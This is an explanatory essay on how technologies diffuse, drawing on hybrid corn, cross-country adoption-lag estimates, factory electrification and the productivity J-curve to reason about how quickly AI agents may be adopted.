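# What the spread of electricity, mobile phones and the internet implies for the pace of AI agent deployment

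## How the spread of a technology is measured

The diffusion of a technology is its spread among possible users after it first becomes available. Social scientists have measured it since the 1940s and 1950s, when they traced how hybrid corn seed spread among farms in the United States. Economists have since compiled similar records for electricity, telephones, computers and the internet. These records may help predict how soon people will widely use AI agents, which can already finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

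An AI assistant, such as a chatbot, answers or drafts while a person directs each step. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction. The OECD similarly defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) illustrates the difference with travel planning: an assistant can draw up an itinerary, whereas an agent can also book the trip and check that it does not clash with other plans. An agent's tools are the software through which it acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of fetching information from a website and clicking a button for the user. The same model can serve as an assistant or an agent, so a survey that asks people only whether they "use AI" cannot separate the two uses.

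Agents' capabilities are the easiest part to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

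Capability of this kind does not translate directly into use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can take over every job. The test tasks resemble work for a newcomer who knows nothing of the project, come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people and results that cannot be scored this way. Performance on a company's own work is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, yet fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

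The spread of agents, as distinct from their capability, has two measures. First use is the share of people or firms that use agents at all, and intensity of use is the amount of work they hand over. Most of the classic theory of diffusion concerns first use, and it began with studies of hybrid corn.

### The S-curve

Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing selected inbred lines. It yields roughly 15 to 20 per cent more than the open-pollinated varieties it replaced. In Iowa its share of the corn acreage rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Farmers in Alabama began planting it about twelve years later and adopted it half as fast. Griliches (1957) set out to explain such differences in *Hybrid Corn*, using yearly acreage figures for 31 states and 132 districts within them.

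Almost everywhere the share followed an S-curve: it rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Griliches summarised each area's record with a logistic curve, which in a convenient form is

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here S(t) is the share at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption finally settles. The speed, r, governs how steeply the curve climbs, and m is the midpoint, the date at which the share reaches half its ceiling and is growing fastest. (Griliches wrote a + bt where this version has r(t − m), so his b is the speed and his midpoint is −a/b.)

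The curve gets its shape from its growth rate, r × S × (1 − S/K), where r is the speed, S is the share so far, and 1 − S/K is the fraction of the ceiling K still to fill. Early on, that fraction is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Near the end, few potential adopters remain and growth slows towards zero.

The time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling depends only on r. Rearranging the formula gives ln(S/(K − S)) = r(t − m). The left side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, at 10 per cent of the ceiling and ln(9), or about +2.2, at 90 per cent, so the rise takes about 4.4/r years. Griliches estimated r at 1.02 for Iowa, which gives 4.3 years, and at 0.51 for Alabama, which gives 8.6 years.

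| State | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) | Speed r | Curve reaches 10% of ceiling | Curve reaches 90% of ceiling | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 100% | 1.02 | 1936 | 1940 | 4.3 |
| North Dakota | 65% | 0.43 | 1939 | 1950 | 10.2 |
| Alabama | 80% | 0.51 | 1948 | 1956 | 8.6 |

The ceilings, speeds and starting dates in the table are Griliches's estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from them with the formula. North Dakota started well before Alabama but took longer to make the change and levelled off lower. A single number for the speed of a technology's spread can therefore mislead.

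Griliches traced all three differences largely to profit. The starting date depended on seed suppliers, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and seed companies went first to the densest markets. Good hybrids did not reach the South until the middle of the 1940s, so southern farmers were not to blame for the delay before then. Speed depended on the farmers, who switched faster where the gain per acre and the corn acreage per farm were larger. Ceilings stayed low where yields were poor and erratic. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, put the ceiling in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas at only 30 to 60 per cent.

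The same approach worked outside farming. The economist Edwin Mansfield applied it to twelve major innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, according to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a review by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Most of those innovations required a large purchase of new equipment. Profit and the size of the initial investment accounted for most of the variation in how fast they spread.

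The logistic curve is a good summary of a process that is largely complete, and Griliches treated it only as a summary. He found each ceiling by trying different values until the data fell on a straight line when plotted on special graph paper. He also discarded every observation below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent of the ceiling, because such figures are prone to large percentage errors. For a technology in its first years, all the data may fall below the 5 per cent cutoff.

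A technology's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, which makes long-range forecasts unreliable. If two technologies both start at 1 per cent with a speed of 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 per cent and the other 30 per cent, their shares after two years are about 7 and 6 per cent, a gap that most surveys could not detect. After five years they are 60 and 25 per cent. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons for the same reason. When data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

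The formula also leaves out events that affect adoption. Griliches later noted that time in his curve was essentially exogenous, meaning that adoption advanced with the calendar and nothing inside the model drove it. The economic historian Richard Sutch argues, however, that the severe drought of 1936 led farmers to adopt hybrid seed sooner than they might otherwise have.

### Why adoption takes time

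Even if hybrid seed was better, Iowa farmers did not all plant it at once, partly because adopters differ. Ryan and Gross found in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that the seed went from experiment to practically universal use in a little over ten years, which they considered remarkably quick, yet some farmers adopted it ten years before others. A farmer with a large corn acreage gains more from the same improvement than one with a small acreage. If the cost of switching falls steadily and most farms are of middling size, the largest farms adopt first, then the bulk, then the smallest, and total adoption follows an S-curve even if farmers never talk to each other.

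Most farmers in the Iowa study had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was chiefly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. Learning from others also produces an S-curve. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again at the end because few people are left to adopt. Griliches pointed out that the larger the difference between two seeds, the fewer seasons a farmer needs to be sure of it.

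These two explanations fit the same data about equally well but lead to different forecasts. If differences among adopters set the pace, a fall in price speeds adoption at once, whereas if learning sets it, cheaper seed helps less than a convincing demonstration nearby.

Some technologies become more useful to each user as more people adopt them. The first owner of a telephone has nobody to call, and each new subscriber adds someone. Critical mass is the number of users beyond which this effect keeps adoption going. Below that number, even a good product can stall for years. Hybrid seed had no such threshold, since one farmer's harvest did not depend on how many others had bought the seed.

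A complement is something a technology needs in order to bring benefits, such as skills, wiring, data, software or a reorganised workplace. Fink and colleagues give the example of the motor car, which needed roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as factories. Complements often cost more than the technology itself and take longer to build, and different people usually have to build them. Corn breeders removed the need for one complement, new planting machines. Early crossed seed was very expensive, and its kernels came in sizes that ordinary planters could not handle. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed the double cross, a cross between two crosses, which solved both problems. Farmers could then keep their planters, which must have saved years.

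Lastly, institutional barriers such as laws, regulators, monopolies, organised interests or internal rules can delay or prevent adoption, even when nobody disputes a technology's merits. Griliches found that hybrid corn reached the Southeast late partly because of obstacles to private seed companies there. Unlike slow learning, such a barrier may hold adoption near zero for a long time and then let it jump when the rule changes. A smooth curve fitted to the early years would not predict the jump.

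### First use and intensity of use

Griliches measured the spread of hybrid seed by the acres planted with it. A count of farmers who had tried the seed would have produced an earlier curve, because almost no farmer planted the whole crop with it on the first attempt. In Iowa, farmers typically started with a small fraction of their land and planted more the next year after seeing the result. First-time users began planting a larger share of their land only very late in the process, presumably because they could by then see their neighbours' results.

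The same gap can be far wider for office software. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in an office have started using an AI agent, and that each of them hands it one hour of a forty-hour week. The share of people who use it is 80 per cent. The share of work done with it is 80 hours out of 4,000, or 2 per cent. In general,

share of work = share of people who use it × share of their work that users hand over

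If users and non-users work similar hours, the share of work done by AI agents is the share of people who use them multiplied by the average share of their work that users hand over. Suppose 80 people in an office of 100 each hand over one hour of a 40-hour week. Adoption is 80 per cent, but agents do only 2 per cent of the work. Persuading the other twenty people to do the same would raise that share to only 2.5 per cent, whereas it would rise to 20 per cent if the existing users handed over ten hours each. Adoption can therefore be nearly complete when the transfer of work to agents has hardly begun.

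Users can also differ enormously in how much they use a technology. Udinmwen reports that top AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing bills for coding agents. A survey of first use counts such a researcher the same as a colleague who tried an agent on a single afternoon. Economists distinguish the extensive margin (how many people use a technology) from the intensive margin (how much each person uses it). The intensive margin is harder to observe because measuring it requires records from inside farms, firms and households. Agents also have no agreed unit of use comparable to the acre. Hours of human work replaced, money spent and number of actions taken would each give a different answer.

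The choice of measure affects the shape of the adoption curve as well as its level. Fink and colleagues describe work by Diego Comin and co-authors, who found that a country's use of a technology does not usually follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use. One reason is that intensity has no natural ceiling. The share of farmers who plant hybrid seed cannot exceed 100 per cent, but a household can keep finding new uses for electricity for decades after it is connected.

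The ceiling on first use of agents is equally clear, but the limit on how much work people can usefully hand over to them rises with every improvement in the models. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Griliches expected ceilings to move as breeders produced better hybrid corn, but his data let him treat them as fixed almost everywhere.

Studies that follow many technologies across many countries separately estimate the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and how intensively the country uses it after that. The two need not change together. Fink and colleagues estimate that average lags fell from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to about 15 for those invented after 2000, while developing economies still used technologies only about half as intensively as advanced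 ones.

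## Two centuries of cross-country estimates

Estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use need long records from many countries. The largest collection is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology data set, or CHAT, which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled with a series of co-authors. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) lists figures for 104 technologies in 161 countries. Some series start in the early nineteenth century, and the data end in 2003. Of the technologies, 44 are in healthcare, and the rest range from tractors, looms and steel furnaces to cheques, cable television, electricity and the internet.

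Most of these series are national totals. Some measure machines, such as the tonnage of ships in use. Others measure output, such as tonnes of steel from a particular kind of furnace, or users, such as households that subscribe to cable television. Few give the share of potential adopters that Griliches plotted for hybrid corn, because a share requires surveys of individual farms or firms and a decision about who counts as a potential adopter. A national total avoids both problems, but it mixes the number of users with how much each of them uses, and it does not directly show when the technology arrived.

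### Estimating arrival and intensity from one curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) solved this by estimating the adoption lag from the shape of a country's curve and the intensity of use from its height. On a logarithmic scale, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives, then flattens towards a straight upward line. A curve that still bends sharply in 1950 therefore suggests a later arrival than one that is nearly straight by then.

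The bend comes from an economic model. In the model a technology is a stream of successive versions, such as ever better tractors, and a country becomes more productive as it takes up more of them. An extra version adds a great deal when the country has only a few and very little when it has many. Leaving out a term for income per head, the resulting formula is

ln(use) = h + ln(GDP) + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

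Here t is the year, T is the year the technology arrived in the country, h is the height of the country's curve, b is the long-run trend, and c is the strength of the bend. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

The last term adds c/(t − T) to the yearly growth of use. Suppose c is 1 and use in 1950 is growing about 10 per cent a year faster than GDP and the trend would imply. Then t − T is 10, and the technology arrived in 1940. If the excess is only 2 per cent, t − T is 50 and the technology arrived in 1900. The calculation does not depend on the level of use, so a country that adopted early can use less of the technology than one that adopted late.

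One country's series is rarely good enough to estimate all four unknowns. In the working version of the article, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn therefore assume that b and c are the same everywhere. They estimate both from American data, which they consider the most reliable, and then estimate only h and T for each other country.

Comin and Hobijn, for example, date steam and motor ships from an American steamboat patent of 1788. They estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959, giving lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Japan had more tonnage than Argentina, but its curve was steeper, so the method gives Japan a later arrival and a higher intensity. Each date is the one that best fits a country's whole curve, not the date of its first steamship, and sometimes the fit is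 poor. The formula explains only 14 per cent of the variation in Japan's tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of its merchant fleet.

The assumption of a common bend has held up reasonably well. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated the shared terms from the United States, Britain and France together, then let the bend differ from country to country. In 94 per cent of cases, they could not reject the hypothesis that the bend was the same as in those three countries.

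### Shorter lags, unequal use

Comin and Hobijn estimate an average adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The lag shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before digital technology or post-war globalisation.

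Comin and Hobijn remark that this trend cannot go on forever. Personal computers, which they date from 1973, had an average lag of about 14 years. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade from there, they would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006 and be negative after that. Later studies therefore assume that lags shrink by a constant percentage, so they approach zero without reaching it.

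Countries that were slow to adopt one technology tended to be slow to adopt others, but this could change over time. Sub-Saharan Africa adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the telephone 10 years later, but was only one or two years behind on the newest technologies in the sample. Japan was slow to adopt steamships, matched other industrialised countries on later nineteenth-century inventions, and was five years ahead of them on the oxygen furnace, a steelmaking method of the 1950s.

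Comin and Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They also compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. Their fitted lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other, a gap of 42 years. For a technology invented in 1983, the year they give for the internet's invention, the lags are 11 and 14 years, a gap of about three.

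Poor countries came to adopt new technologies sooner, but they used them less and less intensively relative to the West. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity against the Western average, after allowing for the size of each economy and the date of arrival. They estimate that intensity outside the West was about 55 per cent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and about 24 per cent for one invented in 1983. When they fed both trends into their model, the income gap between Western and non-Western countries grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Differences in arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and differences in intensity in the twentieth.

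By other measures, countries also differ greatly in how much they use technologies, but the differences are not always growing. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that use of a typical technology varies across countries about five times as much as income per head does, and that these differences shrink by about 4 per cent a year. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, updated CHAT and measured use per person. In 1930 the poorest fifth of the 25 countries with data owned 3 per cent as many cars per person as the richest fifth, and by 2020 they owned 33 per cent as many. Across 109 countries, the poorest fifth's electricity consumption per person fell slightly relative to the richest fifth's, from 2.7 per cent in 1970 to 2.5 per cent in 2010.

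These results can both be true. Kenny and Yang compare the same technology at two dates, whereas Comin and Mestieri compare technologies of different ages, each at its long-run level of use. Poor countries can be slowly catching up in cars and still be further behind in computers than they once were in railways.

Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) extended the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added electric cars, solar and wind power, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The average lag across all 31 technologies is 41 years.

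| Technology | Year of invention used | Countries with a usable estimate | Average lag (years) | Average intensity of use, all countries (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 43% |
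| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 44% |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 110% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 135% |

The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the only technologies that recent, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years in the table. The 15-year figure may instead cover technologies invented since 1950, whose lags average between 16 and 17 years.

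Adoption lags depend more on the technology than on the country adopting it. Considered separately, differences between technologies account for 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28 per cent. These shares overlap because many countries have data for only some technologies. Without the overlap, technologies account for 44 per cent and countries for 14 per cent. Another 14 per cent could be due to either, and 28 per cent is unexplained. A forecast of how soon a new technology will arrive therefore depends heavily on which older technology the forecaster uses as a model.

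The finding that developing economies use technologies 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones probably understates the gap. That figure is the average of all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for advanced economies, which average 100 per cent by construction. Without those 347, the average for developing economies is about 43 per cent.

Mobile networks are the exception, with intensities around or above 100 per cent, and Fink and colleagues take them as evidence that the long divergence has begun to reverse. But their network figures include everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Measured by mobile phone users, intensity is 43 per cent, about the same as for electricity.

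### The lag for a technology invented in 2025

Fink and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the lag against the year of invention, counted from 1820. They do not extend it to the present, but their published coefficients make this easy. The year 2025 is 205 years after 1820, so for all countries and all technologies

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × 205 = 2.07

and the lag is e^2.07, or about 8 years. They also fit separate lines for inventions before and after 1990 and for advanced and developing economies. Extending each of them to 2025 gives very different answers.

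| Inventions used to fit the line | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 years | 9.8 years | 7.7 years |
| Before 1990 | 10.6 years | 11.4 years | 11.6 years |
| After 1990 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

In the three lines for all countries, the lag on the full sample halves for every 62 years later that a technology was invented. The figure is 75 years for the older inventions alone and 12 years for the newer ones.

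That last rate depends entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, the only technologies in the sample invented after 1990. The line passes through three dates, with average lags of 8, 7 and 2 years, so 4G accounts for nearly all of the steep fall. Only 12 of the 90 estimates used to calculate the rate are for advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about that group.

The three networks are also probably not separate technologies. An operator that installs 4G already has masts, customers and a billing system from its previous network. In Comin and Hobijn's model, an improved tractor is a new version of an old technology, with no adoption lag of its own, and by that rule the three networks are one technology. The 1.3-year figure is better understood as an estimate of how fast the next upgrade to an existing network would spread. It would apply to AI agents only to the extent that firms can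 treat an agent as an upgrade to software they already run.

The full-sample lines have a different fault. They give developing countries a shorter lag than advanced ones, 7.7 years against 9.8, although advanced economies have consistently adopted earlier. Developing countries started from much longer lags, about 94 years against 39 for a technology invented in 1820, but their lags fell by 1.22 per cent for each later year of invention, against 0.68 per cent in advanced economies. The lines therefore cross at about 1980, and beyond that date they continue the earlier rate of catch-up even though no gap remains.

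With Comin and Mestieri's coefficients, which come from a similar but smaller sample, the lines cross in the second half of this century. For 2025 the coefficients give 7.7 years for Western countries and 9.0 for the rest. A modest change in the data moves the crossing by almost a century, so neither pair of lines is a good guide to the gap between rich and poor countries today. But the combined figure is about 8 years in both studies.

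But 8 years is only a central estimate. The full-sample line gives 14 years for a technology invented in 1973, which is how long mobile phones and personal computers took. Electric cars, which Fink and colleagues date from the same year, took 37. The line gives about 17 years for solar power, which took 56, and 13 for the internet, which took 6. For 4G it gives between 9 and 10, but the actual average was 2. A technology invented in 2025 would take some 25 years to arrive if it were slower than the line by the same proportion as solar power, and less than two if it were faster by the same proportion as 4G.

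### Weak points in the estimates

The choice of invention date has a large effect on recent lags. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but they date 2G, 3G and 4G from their public launches in Finland, Japan and Norway. Years of development therefore count towards the lag of an electric car but not that of a mobile network, and this alone makes the newest technologies look faster. For generative AI, the lag is close to zero if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but already more than five years if counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

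Some lags seem to reflect when record-keeping began. The term ln(t − T) is defined only for years after T, so the method cannot place a technology's arrival later than a country's first figure. The median and 99th percentile lags for tractors are both 69 years. Counted from the invention date of 1892, that puts tractors' arrival in 1961, when the Food and Agriculture Organization's tractor statistics begin. Fertiliser shows the same pattern, also at 1961. The median lags for 2G and 4G put their arrival in 2000 and 2012, the first years of those series. Tractors were certainly in use in many countries before 1961, and the true lags for the networks may also be shorter than the estimates.

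Many estimates fail basic checks. Fink and colleagues discard any that imply adoption more than ten years before invention and any that are not statistically significant, which leaves 57 per cent. They keep 71 of 73 estimates for mobile phones, but only 49 of 139 for the telephone and 23 of 110 for 2G. Comin and Hobijn, who kept about two-thirds of theirs, give three reasons for the failures. Noisy data can hide the bend, so the method places the technology's arrival far in the past. In some African countries, use followed an irregular path during decolonisation or civil war. Where the data begin long after the technology arrived, little of the bend is left to measure.

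The checks suit old technologies better than new ones. The ten-year allowance is small beside the 119-year lag of steamships but five times the average lag of 4G. In at least a tenth of the accepted estimates for 4G, the technology arrives a year or more before its invention. The significance test, by contrast, tends to reject estimates for technologies that really did arrive almost at once, because their estimated lags would not differ significantly from zero. The fitted lines also leave out lags of zero or less, which have no logarithm. This removes 38 estimates, all for the fastest adoptions.

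A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out technologies that disappointed or never spread beyond a few rich countries. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 of the 104 technologies in CHAT because they had wide coverage in rich and poor countries and data on the early phase of diffusion. They assumed that these 25 were representative of everything invented over two centuries. The average of 41 to 45 years therefore covers only successful technologies, as does the figure of 8 years for 2025.

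The selection is even stricter for recent inventions. The data of Fink and colleagues end in 2023, so nobody could observe a lag of more than 14 years for a technology invented in 2009. One that will eventually take 40 years to spread has too little data to enter the sample. This selection may explain at least part of the acceleration since 1990. Some technologies still spread slowly. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, and clean energy technologies typically need decades to reach 1 per cent of their market.

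The same report contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to reach countries around the world, with generative AI, which had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release. WIPO attributes the difference to infrastructure, since a language model runs over existing internet connections, whereas an electric car needs charging stations. The explanation is convincing, but the two figures measure different things. The four decades come from curves fitted to national totals, in which a single traveller's car would not count as the technology's arrival, while the few days refer to the first people in each country to open a website. Nobody can yet estimate a comparable lag for generative AI, because Comin and Hobijn require more than ten yearly figures per country, and at the end of 2026 there are at most five.

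A delay of days is probably the more relevant figure for software that people reach through a browser, and it may apply to AI agents as well. But it doesn't show how much people will use them. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures a country's lag in use as the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as that country does now. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, when Ford sold the first Model T. Personal computers arrived in 1987 on average in Fink and colleagues' data, but around 2000 a third of countries still had fewer computers per person than the United States had in 1981.

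## Electricity: waiting for complements

American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it, but their output per hour of work did not surge until the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) and offered it as a parallel to the weak productivity growth of the early computer age. Devine (1983) had already traced the engineering history in *From Shafts to Wires*. David and Devine both argue that motors brought large gains only in factories designed around them.

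| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

According to Devine's figures for American manufacturing, output per hour rose by 28 per cent in the twenty years to 1919, while electric motors came to supply over half of factory power, and by 72 per cent in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise in the 1920s.

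### From shafts to wires

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

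The first factories to use electric power replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Owners valued electricity at this stage as a way to bring power from a distant river or coal depot, and nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some firms began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. The General Electric works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A department could now stop its motor when it had no work, or run overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the factory. Group drive also gave architects some freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six separate wings, which would have been hard to drive with belts from a single main shaft. Within each shop, however, the machines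 still stood along a shaft.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved only 0.1 to 0.75 per cent of the total, which gave factories little reason to switch.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without shafts, a firm could arrange its machines in the order the work passed through them and move one without disturbing the rest. Overhead cranes could travel where belts had been. The United States Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. Manufacturers who described their experience to engineering societies around 1900 often reported 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, and nobody compared their factories with similar ones that had kept their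 shafts, so the typical gain may well have been smaller. Still, it would have to be far smaller to be as low as the fuel savings.

In 1900 most firms lacked several things that unit drive required, including enough motor capacity. A motor that drives a group of machines needs only enough power for the group's average load, but a motor that drives a single machine must handle that machine's peak load, so unit drive often required five to seven times as much capacity. Suitable machines were also scarce, because toolmakers had always designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products to unit drive.

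The supply of electricity was also a bottleneck. In 1909 factories themselves generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities, whose large steam turbines had made electricity much cheaper. Engineers who knew how to use electricity were scarce too. The Detroit Edison Company announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation work for free.

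No one collected statistics on which factories used which system. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. The share of power in the table therefore rose before the adoption of unit drive, the change that mattered most, much as the number of farmers who had tried hybrid corn rose before the acreage planted with it.

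### Why owners kept their old factories

Unit drive had advocates before 1900, so ignorance cannot explain a delay of twenty years or more in adopting it. A simple calculation shows why a sensible owner might have waited.

Suppose that a batch of goods costs $100 to make in a new belt-driven factory: $45 for materials, $40 for wages and $15 for the building and machinery. An electric factory gets 25 per cent more output from the same workers and equipment, so wages per batch fall to $32 and building and machinery costs fall to $12. Materials cost the same, and fuel costs are too small to matter.

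| Cost per batch | Existing belt-driven factory | New belt-driven factory | New electric factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Wages | $40 | $40 | $32 |
| Building and machinery | already paid | $15 | $12 |
| Total still to pay | $85 | $100 | $89 |
| Total if wages rise by half | $105 | $120 | $105 |

Anyone building a new factory saves $11 a batch by making it electric. But an owner whose belt-driven factory still works has already paid for it, and would lose $4 a batch by replacing it. Competition doesn't force the change, because the old factory still covers its running costs even if rivals with electric factories push the price down to $89. Replacing it saves money only when wear and breakdowns add more than $4 to the cost of a batch, which takes eight years if they add 50 cents more each year.

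Devine reports that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and that utilities sold their services more easily to firms putting up new buildings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise argue that electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing serviceable plants was unprofitable. High investment in the 1920s then let many firms start afresh. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups between the 1910s and the 1920s, which suggests a cause common to most of manufacturing.

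Electricity was only part of that cause. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. As the last row of the table shows, if wages rise by half and other costs stay the same, the old factory loses its whole advantage, even if it has not aged. An owner might therefore have rebuilt in the 1920s because labour had become expensive, and used electricity to save labour.

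Closing a factory also throws away what people have learned in it. Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, model this loss. In their model, a plant keeps the design from the year it opened, and its staff gradually learn to run it better. New designs improve faster from 1869, but owners hesitate to replace old plants because a new one is at first only slightly better than an old one that its staff know well. Plants with the newer designs take 45 years to produce half of all output.

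When Atkeson and Kehoe reran the model with much less accumulated know-how in the old plants, the 45 years fell to 27. When they let existing plants use the improvements without rebuilding, the figure was 25. The model also closely matches the speed of the historical change. Electricity went from 5 to 50 per cent of factory power in about 20 years, and new designs in the model cover the same range in 19. These results are good evidence that the explanation can produce a delay of the right length, but weaker evidence that it did, because the model uses learning rates from American plants in 1988 and counts every plant built from 1869 onwards as electric, although no factory ran on electric motors before the 1880s.

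### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may have been an illusion of measurement. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as what remains of output growth after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

The formula works badly when a firm spends money on things that statisticians do not count as capital, such as a new way of organising work or the training that goes with it. For example, a factory's 100 workers might make 100 units a year. One year the owner takes ten of them off production to plan a new layout, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the planners have produced something of lasting value. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new layout raises output to 120.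 Measured productivity rises by a third, which is too high because part of the increase is a return on the previous year's planning.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after the shape of the measurement error, which dips below zero and then rises above it. They expect it with any general purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, leads to further inventions and can be used in many industries. The dip lasts while firms add to their unmeasured assets faster than to their other capital.

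Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate how much firms spend in this way. If a firm invests a dollar in computers and its market value rises by several dollars, they attribute the difference to unrecorded assets that came with the computers. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly. If a share price is high because the firm faces little competition, or because investors are too optimistic, they can wrongly count the extra value as investment in complements.

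Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in a revised version of their paper that true US productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The published article by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) repeats the 2017 figure. The widening gap means that official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, decades after firms began to buy computers.

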